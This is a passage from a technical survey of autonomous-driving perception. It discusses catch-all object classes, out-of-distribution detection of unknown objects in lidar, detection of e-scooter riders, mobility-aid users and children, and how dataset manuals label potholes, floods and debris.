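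*Occ3D* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) divides the space around the car into small cubes instead of drawing boxes around objects. A model has to predict whether each cube is free or occupied, and by what. Objects outside the named classes (16 in the nuScenes version, 14 in the Waymo version) go in a class called "general object". The team considers this class essential for safety because detectors with fixed lists typically miss such objects. A model that gets the name wrong may still mark the space as occupied, which is enough for a planner to avoid it. But the cubes in the nuScenes version are 40 centimeters wide, so a trash bin 60 centimeters across and a meter tall fills only about six of them.

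### How well models learn "other"

SemanticKITTI scores each class by intersection over union (IoU), the number of points that a model correctly assigns to the class divided by the number that either the model or the annotators assigned to it. The best network that Behley and colleagues tested, DarkNet53Seg, reached 86.4% on cars and 22.6% on other-vehicle. For ground surfaces, it reached 91.8% on road, 64.8% on parking areas and 27.9% on other-ground.

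Rarity probably explains most of the gap between cars and other-vehicle. The gap does not show that catch-all classes are harder than named ones, because some named classes also scored low, with trucks at 25.5% and motorcyclists at 4.7%. Three other networks each scored about the same on trucks as on other-vehicle, with a difference of no more than about three points.

These scores also come from recordings made around the same German city as the training data. They measure how well a network recognizes more buses, trams and trailers like those it trained on, and a vehicle of a new type could fare much worse. A network computes the raw score for class k as

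zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

where h is its internal description of the object, a list of numbers, and wₖ and bₖ are learned. Cars resemble each other, so many examples pull w toward the same pattern. The members of other-vehicle have no common look, so the network learns something closer to "tram, caravan or trailer" than to "a vehicle that is none of the named ones". A combine harvester would get a high score only if its description happened to resemble one of those.

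A catch-all class changes meaning when somebody adds a separate class for objects it used to include. SemanticKITTI's other-vehicle includes buses, but Waymo's lidar list has a separate class for them, so its "Other Vehicle" presumably does not. If the SemanticKITTI team added a bus class, annotators would have to find every bus in other-vehicle and relabel it. Scores for other-vehicle from before and after the change would not be comparable, because the class would contain different objects.

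### Testing with classes left out of training

Researchers can simulate new objects by withholding a class that annotators have already labeled:

1. Choose one or more classes to treat as unknown.
2. Remove them from the training data.
3. Train a detector on the remaining classes.
4. Run it on recordings that contain the withheld objects, and match its boxes to the labels.
5. Give each matched box an "unknown" score, and measure how well the score separates unknown objects from known ones.

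Engineers can withhold objects from training in two ways, which simulate different situations. If they delete only the labels, as in the typical MMDetection3D pipeline, the detector trains on the withheld objects as background. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024) instead dropped every training scene that contained any of the nine void classes of nuScenes. This removed about 35% of the training data, but mAP on the ten benchmark classes fell only from 55.6% to 54.1%.

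### Scores that flag an unknown object

The simplest rules use the raw scores z that the detector computes anyway, or the probabilities p from a softmax over them. In each formula, a higher u means that the object is more likely to be unknown:

- Maximum probability: u = 1 − max pₖ
- Maximum score: u = −max zₖ
- Energy: u = −ln Σ exp(zₖ)

The rules can disagree. The invented example below has three classes and no background class.

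| Object | Raw scores for vehicle / pedestrian / cyclist | Highest probability | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearby car | 8 / 1 / 0 | 99.9% | −8.0 |
| Cargo tricycle | 5 / 5 / 5 | 33% | −6.1 |
| Mattress on the road | 1 / −3 / −3 | 96% | −1.0 |

Maximum probability depends only on the differences between scores, so it flags the tricycle, whose scores are tied, but accepts the mattress as a vehicle. Energy depends on the overall level of the scores, so it flags the mattress most strongly. But the energy rule would also flag a distant car with scores of 2, −3 and −3, which would have an energy of −2.0.

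Other rules measure distance in the network's feature space. Wong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving*, developed an early version at Uber's self-driving unit. Their network computes a list of F numbers, φ, for each lidar point, and a typical value μₖ with a spread σₖ for each detected object and for the road. It scores how well a point fits object k as

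sₖ = −‖φ − μₖ‖² / (2σₖ²) − (F/2) ln σₖ²

The method assigns each point to the object it fits best, unless every fit is worse than a learned constant. It then groups the leftover points into unknown objects by their positions and features.

The network had classes for vehicles, pedestrians, motorbikes and road. It found 71% of the 10,127 labeled unknown objects in the test recordings and 67% of those in a separate set of curated recordings. But training appears to have treated points outside the named classes as examples that fit no class. If so, the network had already trained on many of the kinds of object in the first test, and the 71% is weaker evidence of how well it finds kinds it had never encountered.

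The last approach is to train a small extra network, or outlier head, to recognize unknown objects. Kösel and colleagues attached one to a trained CenterPoint detector. The head takes the detector's features at the center of a box, the box itself and the class scores, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Since the researchers had no unknown objects to train on, they made some by scaling each dimension of known objects separately, by a factor of 0.1 to 0.5 or 1.5 to 3.

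### Results on nuScenes

The table shows the share of unknown objects that pass as known when the threshold lets 95% of known objects pass. *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a second version of CenterPoint that divides space into vertical columns (pillars) instead of small blocks (voxels).

| Rule | Voxel version | Pillar version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum probability | 44.6% | 46.0% |
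| Maximum score | 55.9% | 66.9% |
| Energy | 73.8% | 89.2% |
| Probability density of the features | 85.9% | not tested |
| Outlier head trained on distorted objects | 37.0% | 66.7% |
| ALOOD | 37.3% | 38.8% |

Energy scoring does badly, perhaps because many known objects are distant and get low scores for every class, like the distant car above. The outlier head gets the best result on one version of the detector but does worse than the simplest rule on the other, so a head that works on one detector may not work on another.

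ALOOD trains a small layer that maps the detector's features for each object to the features a language model computes for a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian". At run time it compares an object's mapped features v with the sentence features tₖ for each of the ten classes, and flags the object if

‖v‖ × max cos(v, tₖ)

is low. It needs no unknown objects for training, not even artificial ones.

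Even the best rules would raise many false alarms. The validation recordings have 204,528 labeled objects of known classes and 4,513 of unknown classes. If the detector found all of them, a rule that flags 5% of the known objects and 63% of the unknown ones would raise about 10,200 false alarms and 2,800 correct ones.

The unknown objects are also not very diverse. Pushable and pullable objects make up 74% of them and debris another 14%. There are only 16 personal-mobility devices and no wheelchairs.

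### Objects that the detector never found

These percentages cover only objects for which the detector output a box. Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2024) checked in *HD-OOD3D* how many unknown objects that leaves out. With their settings, only 12.9% of the unknown objects in nuScenes counted toward the score, compared with 45.0% of the known ones. They considered Argoverse 2 a better test because it has more classes and denser lidar data. There they withheld 11 rare classes, and 24.1% of the unknown objects counted toward the score.

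Their own outlier head, trained without labels for the unknown classes, classified 68% of those as known. It therefore flagged about 8% of all the unknown objects (32% of 24%). Training it on the real labels of the withheld classes, which no one would have for a truly new object, raised that share only to about 12%.

Raising the detector's confidence threshold can make this problem worse while improving the published score. When Soum-Fontez and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 0.5, the share of unknown objects included in the score fell from 26% to 12%. The share of those objects that were mistaken for known ones also fell, from 51% to 39%, because the remaining objects were easier. A reader who saw only the second figure would prefer the higher threshold, which missed more hazards. Soum-Fontez and colleagues recommend reporting the detector's recall and these settings with the results.

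The score also depends on which scans are tested. The outlier head's average precision for unknown objects was 20.0% on scans with at least one unknown object and 12.6% on all scans. Most moments on the road contain no unknown object, so the lower figure is closer to the precision a car would get in real driving.

### Are withheld classes really new?

Soum-Fontez and colleagues withheld classes including school buses, articulated buses and motorcycles, but kept ordinary buses and bicycles in the training data. Reporting a school bus as a bus is a mostly harmless mistake, yet the test counts it as a failure to flag an unknown object.

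When a detector has been trained on vehicles similar to a withheld bus, it finds the bus more easily because it already responds to large boxy vehicles, but it has more trouble flagging the bus as unknown because its features resemble those of known classes. A mattress may be easy to tell apart from every known class, but only if the detector outputs a box for it. Results on withheld buses are therefore likely to overstate how often a detector would find something entirely new.

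One way to test a detector on unfamiliar objects is to insert them from elsewhere. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2022), the first study of this problem for lidar detectors that output boxes, inserted objects from simulators and other datasets. Kösel and colleagues argue that inserted objects cast no lidar shadow on what is behind them and reflect the laser with the wrong strength. A detector could score well by picking up on these artifacts without recognizing that the object itself is unfamiliar.

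### CODA

Another approach is to look for real objects that no common class covers. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects 1,500 scenes from KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE, a dataset of a million scenes recorded in China. The scenes contain 5,937 labeled objects in 34 classes, and more than 90% of the objects belong to classes missing from common benchmarks. Each object had to be in the car's possible path or about to enter it, and be either a new type or an unusual example of a common type.

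For ONCE, a program first proposed candidates:

1. Remove the lidar points on the ground and group the rest into clusters.
2. Discard clusters that a pixel-labeling network assigns to background such as road, buildings or vegetation.
3. Discard clusters that an existing detector recognizes as a common class.

This left about a tenth of the scenes, and people then chose 1,057 of them and corrected the boxes.

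The team scored camera-based detectors by average recall, the share of objects found, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how well the boxes overlap. They did not use average precision because CODA labels only the hazards, so a correctly detected parked car would count as a false report. A box counted regardless of the class the detector gave it. The best detector, RetinaNet, reached 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on the dataset it was trained for. It reached 27.5% on CODA's objects from common classes and 9.7% on those from new classes. It found 23% of all the objects under the loosest overlap requirement.

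A detector designed to output "unknown" did no better, with an average recall of 8.3% on all objects and 3.4% on new classes. This test dates from 2022, and newer detectors may do better.

CODA's numbers are hard to interpret as a failure rate on the road because of how its objects were selected. The third step keeps objects that one detector missed, which are likely to be hard for others too. RetinaNet's average recall on the ONCE part alone was 10.2%. The second step may instead remove some of the most dangerous errors from the candidates, because if the pixel-labeling network mistook a trash bin for road, the program discarded the bin.

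### Real hazards in lidar data

*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) provides lidar and camera recordings of strange objects on real roads, including buckets, chairs and surfboards. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, the team came across some of the objects in normal traffic and placed others in a controlled area, where they drove slowly. Because the placed objects were physically there, they cast proper lidar shadows.

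Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the same rules on STU and on SemanticKITTI, treating other-structure and other-object as unknown in the latter. The maximum-score rule had an AP of 53.9% on SemanticKITTI and 0.95% on STU's test recordings. Much of the drop is probably due to the rarity of unknown points in STU, which lowers AP by itself. AUROC, the chance that a random unknown point gets a higher unknown score than a random known one, does not depend on rarity. It fell from 90.7% to 84.5%, so the rule did become worse at separating the points, but by far less than the drop in AP would imply.

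Their own method creates training examples by raising patches of road surface into random lumps and labeling them unknown. It also trains on void points, but with a weaker target, and learns a correction for the imbalance between classes. The team compared several kinds of training on STU's validation recordings:

| Training examples for "unknown" | AP |
| --- | --- |
| Void points only | 2.1% |
| Void points and lumps, treated alike | 11.0% |
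| Lumps only | 67.1% |
| Lumps, with a weaker target for void points | 74.2% |

Li, Xiang and colleagues explain that void consists mostly of a few repeated things, such as trash bins, parking meters and lamps, so a network learns to recognize those. A catch-all class has the same weakness. Adding void as an extra class also cut the network's quality score on the ordinary classes from 52.7% to 27.0%, while their own method kept it at 52.4%.

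On the test recordings, their method reached an AP of 61.3%, more than ten times the previous best. When scored on whole objects, it found 25.6% of the unknown objects with a sufficiently accurate outline, slightly fewer than the 26.1% found by the maximum-score rule. But it made far fewer false reports. The published scores imply that about 40% of the objects it reported were real, compared with about 1% for the maximum-score rule. A planner could not brake for every report from the older rule. The new method's reports would be more useful, but the planner would still get no usable outline for about three out of four unknown objects.

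## Experiments on road users who fit none of the usual classes

The unknown objects in the previous section were mostly carts, trash bins and debris. People on e-scooters or in wheelchairs pose a different problem, because a detector usually has a class that almost fits them. If it reports an e-scooter rider as a pedestrian, the planner at least receives an object in the right place, but the mistake matters once the system predicts where the rider will go.

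### What a wrong class changes

Suppose somebody on an e-scooter is 12 meters from the car's lane and rides toward it at 6 meters per second. The detector reports a pedestrian, and the prediction module moves pedestrians at a typical 1.5 meters per second. After two seconds it expects the rider to be 3 meters closer, but the rider has covered all 12 meters and is in the lane. The prediction is off by

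(6 − 1.5) m/s × 2 s = 9 m

Some e-scooters reach 45 km/h, according to *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022). At that speed, the error would be 22 meters.

Real predictors also use the speed that the tracker measures. A standard way to combine the two is to weight each by its reliability:

v = (v₀/σ₀² + vₘ/σₘ²) / (1/σ₀² + 1/σₘ²)

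where v₀ is the typical speed for the class, σ₀ is how much that speed varies, vₘ is the measured speed and σₘ is its typical error. As calculated earlier, σₘ is about 2.8 meters per second after two frames and 0.2 after ten. The table assumes that the measurement comes out at exactly 6 both times.

| Speed expected from the class | Estimate after 2 frames | Position error two seconds later | Estimate after 10 frames | Position error two seconds later |
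| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian: 1.5 ± 0.5 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 8.7 m | 5.4 m/s | 1.2 m |
| Any person: 3 ± 3 m/s | 4.6 m/s | 2.8 m | 6.0 m/s | under 0.1 m |

The wrong class does most of its harm in the first second after a rider appears from behind a parked van. The broad class "any person" does much better with the scooter, but it also passes more measurement noise into the speed estimate. If a two-frame measurement wrongly showed a person standing at the curb moving at 2.8 meters per second, the pedestrian class would give an estimate of 1.5 meters per second and the broad class 2.9. A car using the broad class might therefore brake for people who are waiting to cross.

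A road user's class can also affect their expected path and who has the right of way. In Germany, for example, drivers must yield to someone pushing a bicycle over a zebra crossing but not to someone riding across it. Traffic law differs by country, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Road user, with a plausible wrong class | Expected speed | Path | Right of way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
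| E-scooter rider or skater as pedestrian | far too low | may leave the sidewalk without slowing down | may lack a pedestrian's priority |
| Cargo tricycle as car | too high | may use a bicycle lane | bicycle rules apply |
| Stroller or cart and its pusher as one pedestrian | about right | the stroller enters the road first | unchanged |
| Horse and rider as cyclist | about right | the horse may shy sideways | drivers may have to pass slowly and leave extra room |
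| Road worker as pedestrian | about right | may stay in the lane instead of crossing it | may have authority to stop traffic |
| Dog as pedestrian | often too low | may turn back suddenly | traffic signals mean nothing to it |

The experiments below cover only some of these cases. None tests horse riders, skaters or animals.

### E-scooter riders

*Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes* (Apurv, Tian and Sherony, 2021) describes an early two-stage detector for e-scooter riders. An existing network first finds people in the image. The program then triples the width of each person's box and extends it downward by a quarter of its height to include any scooter, and a second network classifies the person as a rider or non-rider. The second network alone had a recall above 90%, but the whole pipeline found only about 75% of riders. If the two figures are comparable, the first network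 missed at least one rider in six.

Gilroy and colleagues tested this design on partly hidden riders. They collected 543 images of e-scooter riders and 587 of pedestrians and cyclists, and pasted objects over riders to hide up to 99% of the body. Accuracy was 44% with the earlier design and 60% with their own version, which extends the box further when its shape suggests that the legs are hidden. These scores are useful mainly for comparing the two methods. By their formula, a program that never reported an e-scooter rider would score 52%, more than the earlier design did, so the calculation probably left out the correctly rejected pedestrians and cyclists.

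Newer detectors trained on a separate e-scooter class do far better on ordinary images. In *MicroVision*, Rasch and Pai (2026) labeled 34,866 objects in images from Gothenburg, Sweden. They drew one box around a rider and vehicle, even when the rider was waiting at a light, but labeled a person pushing a vehicle as a pedestrian plus a vehicle. They trained three detectors on these labels. The agreement column shows how consistently three annotators chose the same class on 258 images, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

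| Class | Labeled objects | Annotator agreement | AP, RF-DETR | AP, YOLO11 | AP, Faster R-CNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian | 17,032 | 0.81 | 62.9% | 59.7% | 49.9% |
| Cyclist | 4,772 | 0.92 | 81.3% | 76.6% | 66.9% |
| E-scooter rider | 5,091 | 0.94 | 88.9% | 86.5% | 78.9% |
| Parked bicycle | 4,289 | 0.76 | 59.7% | 51.8% | 43.1% |
| Parked e-scooter | 3,682 | 0.73 | 70.2% | 69.2% | 51.0% |

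All three detectors did best on e-scooter riders. They did worse on pedestrians partly because many pedestrians were small and distant, but RF-DETR still did better on riders among small objects alone (49.9% against 43.8%). A detector can therefore learn to separate e-scooter riders from pedestrians with about 5,000 examples, and annotators can agree on which is which.

Rasch and Pai took the images in one city, mostly by day and in good weather, while walking or riding rather than from a car. They left out mopeds and large cargo cycles because these were rare. When people were pushing bicycles, YOLO11 also sometimes wrongly detected a cyclist in addition to the pedestrian.

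### Wheelchairs, walkers and canes

Most datasets of people with mobility aids come from hospitals or simulators. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an indoor dataset with more than 17,000 images and five classes, including people with crutches and people pushing a wheelchair. X-World, a simulated dataset from 2021, includes wheelchairs and canes.

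For *PMMA* (2026), Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau filmed volunteers in an outdoor parking lot in Montréal from a pole four meters high. They labeled about 28,000 images with nine classes and trained seven detectors. The best AP for people in self-propelled wheelchairs was 72.2%, compared with 44.1% for pedestrians without a mobility aid and 14.0% for people with canes. The detectors often confused cane users with other pedestrians, and wheelchair users with walker users.

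As with children in nuScenes, detectors can have a low AP for canes and still find the people. The confusion still affects prediction, this time by making the expected speed too high. Someone who walks at 0.9 meters per second needs about 7.5 seconds to cross a 6.7-meter road, but at a predicted speed of 1.5 meters per second the crossing would take only 4.5.

Liu and colleagues also ran three trackers on the detections. On one test video with 35 labeled tracks, the best combination of detector and tracker produced 451. The count does not show how many tracks broke because the class changed, but classes this easy to confuse would cause more breaks in any tracker that links only detections of the same class.

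The volunteers were graduate students who don't normally use mobility aids. They shared three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes, and all the filming took place on one day. The training and test images probably show the same few devices, so results for other wheelchairs could be much worse.

The US Federal Highway Administration's *Enhancing Vulnerable Road User Detection and Volumetric Data Quality With Lidar Sensors* (2024) describes a test that compared several kinds of road user in 384 staged crossings past one roadside lidar running its manufacturer's software. Researchers walked or rode across, and a child-sized dummy moved on a belt. Pedestrians, wheelchair users and the dummy crossed at 2 or 5 miles per hour (0.9 or 2.2 meters per second), and cyclists and e-scooter riders at 5 or 10. The table shows how many crossings the system registered.

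| Road user | Slow | Fast | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult on foot | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wheelchair user | 50% | 81% | 66% |
| Cyclist | 78% | 38% | 58% |
| E-scooter rider | 78% | 6% | 42% |
| Child dummy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The system's overall detection rate was higher for wheelchair users than for e-scooter riders, mostly because the groups moved at different speeds. At 5 miles per hour, it registered 81% of wheelchair users, 78% of cyclists and 78% of e-scooter riders. The low overall figure for e-scooters comes almost entirely from the runs at 10 miles per hour. In the slow wheelchair runs, the system missed the user in all 16 trials at the intersection and registered the user in all 16 at a crossing farther away. FHWA notes that people at the intersection started almost directly under the sensor.

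The software had codes for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles but none for scooters or wheelchairs, and FHWA found that it could not tell the road users apart. The test counted completed crossings, so a person the lidar detected for only part of a crossing could count as a miss. The test also used a fixed traffic-counting sensor, so its results are weak evidence about the detectors in cars.

### Children

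FHWA considers its result of zero for the child dummy uncertain because the dummy's path may not have suited the sensor. Tests of camera-based detectors provide better evidence. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that these detectors did clearly worse on children. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets and found that, on average, they missed children 20 percentage points more often than adults. The difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

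Size explains at least part of this. Pedestrians whom every detector missed tended to have small boxes, as did children. A child 1.16 meters tall (the height of the FHWA dummy) at 20 meters looks as tall in an image as a 1.75-meter adult at 30 meters. But the car has less time to respond to the child, who is 10 meters closer.

Cars on sale at the time also struggled with child-sized dummies. In *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019), the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four cars with automatic emergency braking. At 20 miles per hour, they avoided a child dummy in 11% of runs and slowed before impact in another 25%.

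### Clothing and posture

Some people belong to a listed class but do not look like its usual members. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) ran 167 nighttime trials in which they drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h toward an adult dummy on a crosswalk. The dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, a reflective running jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips at the joints. Strips placed there help human drivers recognize a moving person.

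The Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 never slowed down for the dummy with reflective strips at any level of street lighting. The Mazda had cut its speed by 84% on average when the dummy wore plain black clothing under the brightest lighting. The Honda also failed to slow for the reflective jacket. The Subaru Forester stopped in every trial but one, so the failure is not inherent in pedestrian emergency braking systems.

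Kidd and Spivey suggest that the two systems may have taken the strips for separate pieces instead of parts of one human shape. Road workers wear similar strips, but on bright fluorescent fabric, which the test did not include. The AASHTO Journal news item *AAA* covers the automobile association's 2025 tests and reports on the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews wear. At night, the clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. Adding a class for these workers would help only if the training examples included their clothing.

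In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on pedestrians with labeled body joints and found that hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or head. A stroller or a full shopping cart hides much the same part of the person behind it, although the study did not test such cases.

### People directing traffic

A police officer at an intersection may look and move like any other pedestrian, but the officer's hand signals override the traffic light. Even if a system always labeled police officers correctly, the label would not show whether the officer was signaling the vehicle to stop or go. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, tested whether models that take both images and text can interpret such gestures without special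 training. They filmed one actor making gestures such as "stop", "reverse" and "follow" in eight clips of one to four seconds, and asked three open models to choose among nine meanings.

The models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 0.14 and 0.39. Descriptions by licensed drivers scored 0.70 on the same test, so either some of the gestures were ambiguous to people too or the scoring was imprecise. In an informal trial with real traffic images, ChatGPT-4o reported that a girl with her arms at her sides was waving or pointing, an error that could make a car respond to a command nobody gave.

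The tested models, VideoLLaMA2, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2, were small enough to run on one graphics card, and much stronger models have appeared since. The clips also show one person, one or two meters away, in front of a white wall. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what current models could do, and no evidence of how well a model would recognize a gesture from 40 meters away in the rain.

### Separate classes or a broad class with attributes

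A dataset team can label an e-scooter rider as a pedestrian, as a rider in the same class as cyclists, or as a separate class. Manuals differ on this, as an earlier section showed. The table applies each choice to the MicroVision counts. It assumes speeds of 1.5 meters per second for pedestrians, 4 for cyclists and 6 for e-scooters, and a predictor that uses only the average speed of the class.

| Label for e-scooter riders | Examples in the class | Average speed | Position error after two seconds |
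| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian | 22,123 | 2.5 m/s | e-scooters 6.9 m, pedestrians 2.1 m |
| Rider, with cyclists | 9,863 | 5.0 m/s | e-scooters 1.9 m, cyclists 2.1 m |
| Separate class | 5,091 | 6.0 m/s | none on average |

Merging these road users into the largest class gives the detector the most examples but the predictor the least accurate speed. It also makes predictions worse for pedestrians, because the average speed of 2.5 meters per second fits neither group.

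Cyclists' organizations have argued for a separate cyclist class. In 2021 Argo AI, one of the creators of Argoverse 2, published six guidelines drawn up with advice from the League of American Bicyclists. The first, as reprinted by Autonomous Vehicle International, is "Cyclists should be a distinct object class," on the grounds that cyclists behave differently from scooter users and pedestrians. Ford Authority (2021) adds that the class should account for bikes of different shapes and sizes. The League has since published its own guidelines. Waymo's *Advocacy meets innovation* endorses them, including the ability to detect all types of bicycles, and a catalogue entry for the League's *Autonomous Vehicle-Cyclist Interaction Guidelines* lists the robotaxi company Cruise as another supporter. These documents state what a system should do but include no tests of whether a separate class makes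 it safer.

Each additional class also creates borderline cases. In *Mixed Signals*, the published definitions put e-bikes with bicycles and mopeds with motorcycles, but the annotators' instructions put e-bikes with motorcycles and mopeds with Segways. A detector trained on such labels could learn a boundary that depends on which document an annotator followed.

The alternative is one broad class, such as "person", with attributes for details such as "on a scooter", "seated" or "pushing something". All the examples then help the detector find people, and only the attributes depend on the rare ones. Training can add the two parts of the loss:

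L = L(person) + Σ mₐ × L(attribute a), summed over all attributes

where mₐ is 1 if an annotator recorded attribute a for this person and 0 if not. A missing attribute therefore has no effect on training, whereas a missing class can turn the whole person into background. Attributes can also record differences that no class list is likely to include. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, for example, label whether a wheelchair is manual or powered, which could matter for its expected speed.

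The broad class depends on the tracker measuring speed quickly, but the earlier calculation shows that a measurement from two frames is unreliable. Radar can help because it measures speed directly, but only toward or away from the sensor, so it adds little for a scooter crossing in front of the car. A predictor could instead use the attribute for its first estimate and the measured speed afterward. If the detector recognizes the scooter, the predictor would then have a suitable expected speed for the rider from the start.

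None of these studies ran what would be the most direct test, which is to train a detector under each labeling scheme and compare the predicted paths. Researchers could do the detection part on MicroVision by merging its classes and retraining, but the prediction part requires recordings with measured distances, which MicroVision's camera images do not provide.

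## Hazards on or in the road surface

Most driving datasets have object classes for things that stand on the ground and surface classes for the ground itself. A pothole, unlike a wheelchair or a cargo tricycle, has no upright shape for a detector to put a box around. The surface classes mainly record where cars normally drive, so annotators who follow the manuals label potholes, open manholes and flooded lanes as road, and a system that relies on the label treats them as places to drive.

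### How the manuals define road

Cordts and colleagues define the Cityscapes class "road" as "Horizontal surfaces on which cars usually drive". A street under half a meter of water still fits, because cars usually drive there. Their void class "ground" is a fallback for hard-to-classify surfaces, such as zones that cars and pedestrians share. *KITTI-360* (2021), which presents a later dataset, repeats the road definition word for word.

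The nuScenes instructions define drivable surface as any surface, paved or not, that a car can drive on regardless of traffic rules. According to the counts in *NuScenes Dataset*, this class covers 37% of all lidar points that aren't on the recording car. Waymo lists "Road", "Walkable" and "Other Ground" among its lidar classes without defining them. Its maps mark speed bumps, but it has no class for potholes or water. Mapillary Vistas, a dataset of street photographs, is an exception, with separate classes for potholes and manholes.

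The table applies the Cityscapes and nuScenes definitions to six hazards. The entries are inferred from their wording, and individual annotators may have decided differently.

| Hazard | Cityscapes | nuScenes lidar points | Can a car drive over it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pothole | road | drivable surface | depends on depth and speed |
| Open manhole | road | drivable surface | no |
| Steel plate | road | drivable surface | usually |
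| Flooded stretch | road | drivable surface or "other flat" | depends on depth |
| Fire hose | dynamic (void), or road if the annotator skips it | debris, or drivable surface if small enough | usually, at low speed |
| Fallen power cable | as for the hose | as for the hose | no, it may be live |

Water on a road is ambiguous in nuScenes because the "other flat" class includes lakes and rivers. *LOSC* (2025) describes a method that labels lidar points with the help of text prompts. Its prompts for "other flat" include "water", "canal" and "ditch", while those for drivable surface include "road" and "lane", so a flooded street fits both sets.

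### Training and scoring on potholes labeled as road

When annotators label a pothole as road, training raises the network's road score for it, as it did for the trash bin labeled as road in an earlier example. The pothole's label, however, is correct by the dataset's definition, so a network that predicted any other class would be marked wrong.

Adding a pothole class would barely change a network's IoU for road. In an image from a camera 1.4 meters above the ground with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a pothole 60 centimeters wide and 50 long covers about 480 pixels at a distance of 15 meters. An average Cityscapes image has about 680,000 road pixels, so mislabeling the pothole as road would lower the network's IoU for road in that image by 0.07 percentage points.

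Road is also an easy class to score well on. Dilation10 reached an IoU of 97.6% for it, but a control experiment by Cordts and colleagues that gave every image the same label map reached 80.0%. A model's score for road therefore gives almost no evidence of how well it recognizes road damage. Floods are probably rare in the data too, since Cityscapes contains only images taken in good or medium weather.

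### Classes for damage and water

Some newer datasets include classes for road damage. *M2S-RoAD* (2025) presents camera and lidar data from rural roads with nine classes: pothole, pothole with water, crack, corrugation, rutting, slippage, drain, bump and manhole. Potholes with water have their own class because reflections distort camera and lidar readings and the water hides the hole's depth. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, most work covers only potholes and cracks, and the one earlier dataset that labeled many kinds of damage by pixel mainly combined existing collections.

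These classes don't indicate severity. Most drains and manholes are harmless, and a shallow pothole has the same label as one that could break a wheel. *Pothole Risk Assessment with Geometrically Grounded Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a system meant to add severity. It outlines each pothole in a dashcam image, measures the outline's area, shape and position relative to the wheels' path, and passes these figures to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which assigns one of three severity classes. The classes are named after depth bands in pavement maintenance manuals (under 2 centimeters, 2 to 5, and over 5), but the system doesn't measure depth, so they describe how severe a pothole looks. The test also starts from boxes that annotators drew, so it doesn't show whether a car would find the potholes by itself.

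Other researchers label whole images. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) tests vision-language models on road scenes from Bangladesh. Each image gets one of twelve categories for its main hazard. Road-surface damage and waterlogging are separate categories, so a broken road under water can be labeled as only one of them. The team deliberately chose difficult scenes, so the images can't be used to estimate how common either hazard is. In earlier work that *Safety4DM* (2026) reviews, Levering and colleagues trained an image classifier on eight kinds of event, including flooding, snow and road collapse. Labels like these might make a car slow down, but they don't give the planner a location to avoid. AGSENet, also in that review, outlines standing water pixel by pixel, which gives its location but not its depth.

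### Debris and other classes defined by use

nuScenes defines one of its object classes by what a car can do. According to its instructions, debris is a movable thing left on the drivable surface that is too large to drive over safely. The same object can pass or fail this test depending on the car. A block of wood 15 centimeters high would hit the underside of a car with 12 centimeters of clearance and pass beneath one with 20. Speed matters as well, so annotators have to assume both a car and a speed. The size test also gives wrong answers for some objects. A power cable 2 centimeters thick passes it and could be deadly, while a large empty cardboard box fails it and would do little harm.

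Other researchers define debris differently. *HazardNet* (2023), which describes a debris detector trained on synthetic objects pasted into real images, includes everything from a small brick to a detached trailer. nuScenes has a trailer class, so its annotators would probably label a detached trailer as a trailer rather than debris.

Detectors do very badly on debris in nuScenes. *AutoExpert* (2025) tests how well general-purpose models can label nuScenes from its annotation instructions and a few example images. It compares five setups that differ in the image detector, its prompts and whether the detector was trained on the examples. Their 3D average precision (AP) was between 40% and 52% for traffic cones, between 7% and 29% for strollers, and at most 0.1% for debris. AP for debris was no better with 2D boxes in the image.

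The definition of the debris class is a more likely cause of this result than a lack of lidar points or rarity. The best prompt the team found was "debris, full trash bags", but whether a trash bag belongs to the class depends on where it lies and whether a car could drive over it. Debris boxes contain 22 lidar points on average, while traffic cone boxes contain fewer than 8. Debris is also less rare than strollers, with about three times as many boxes in nuScenes. Training on the human labels helps only somewhat, since the late-fusion detector from an earlier section learned from many debris boxes and still reached an AP of only 11.4%.

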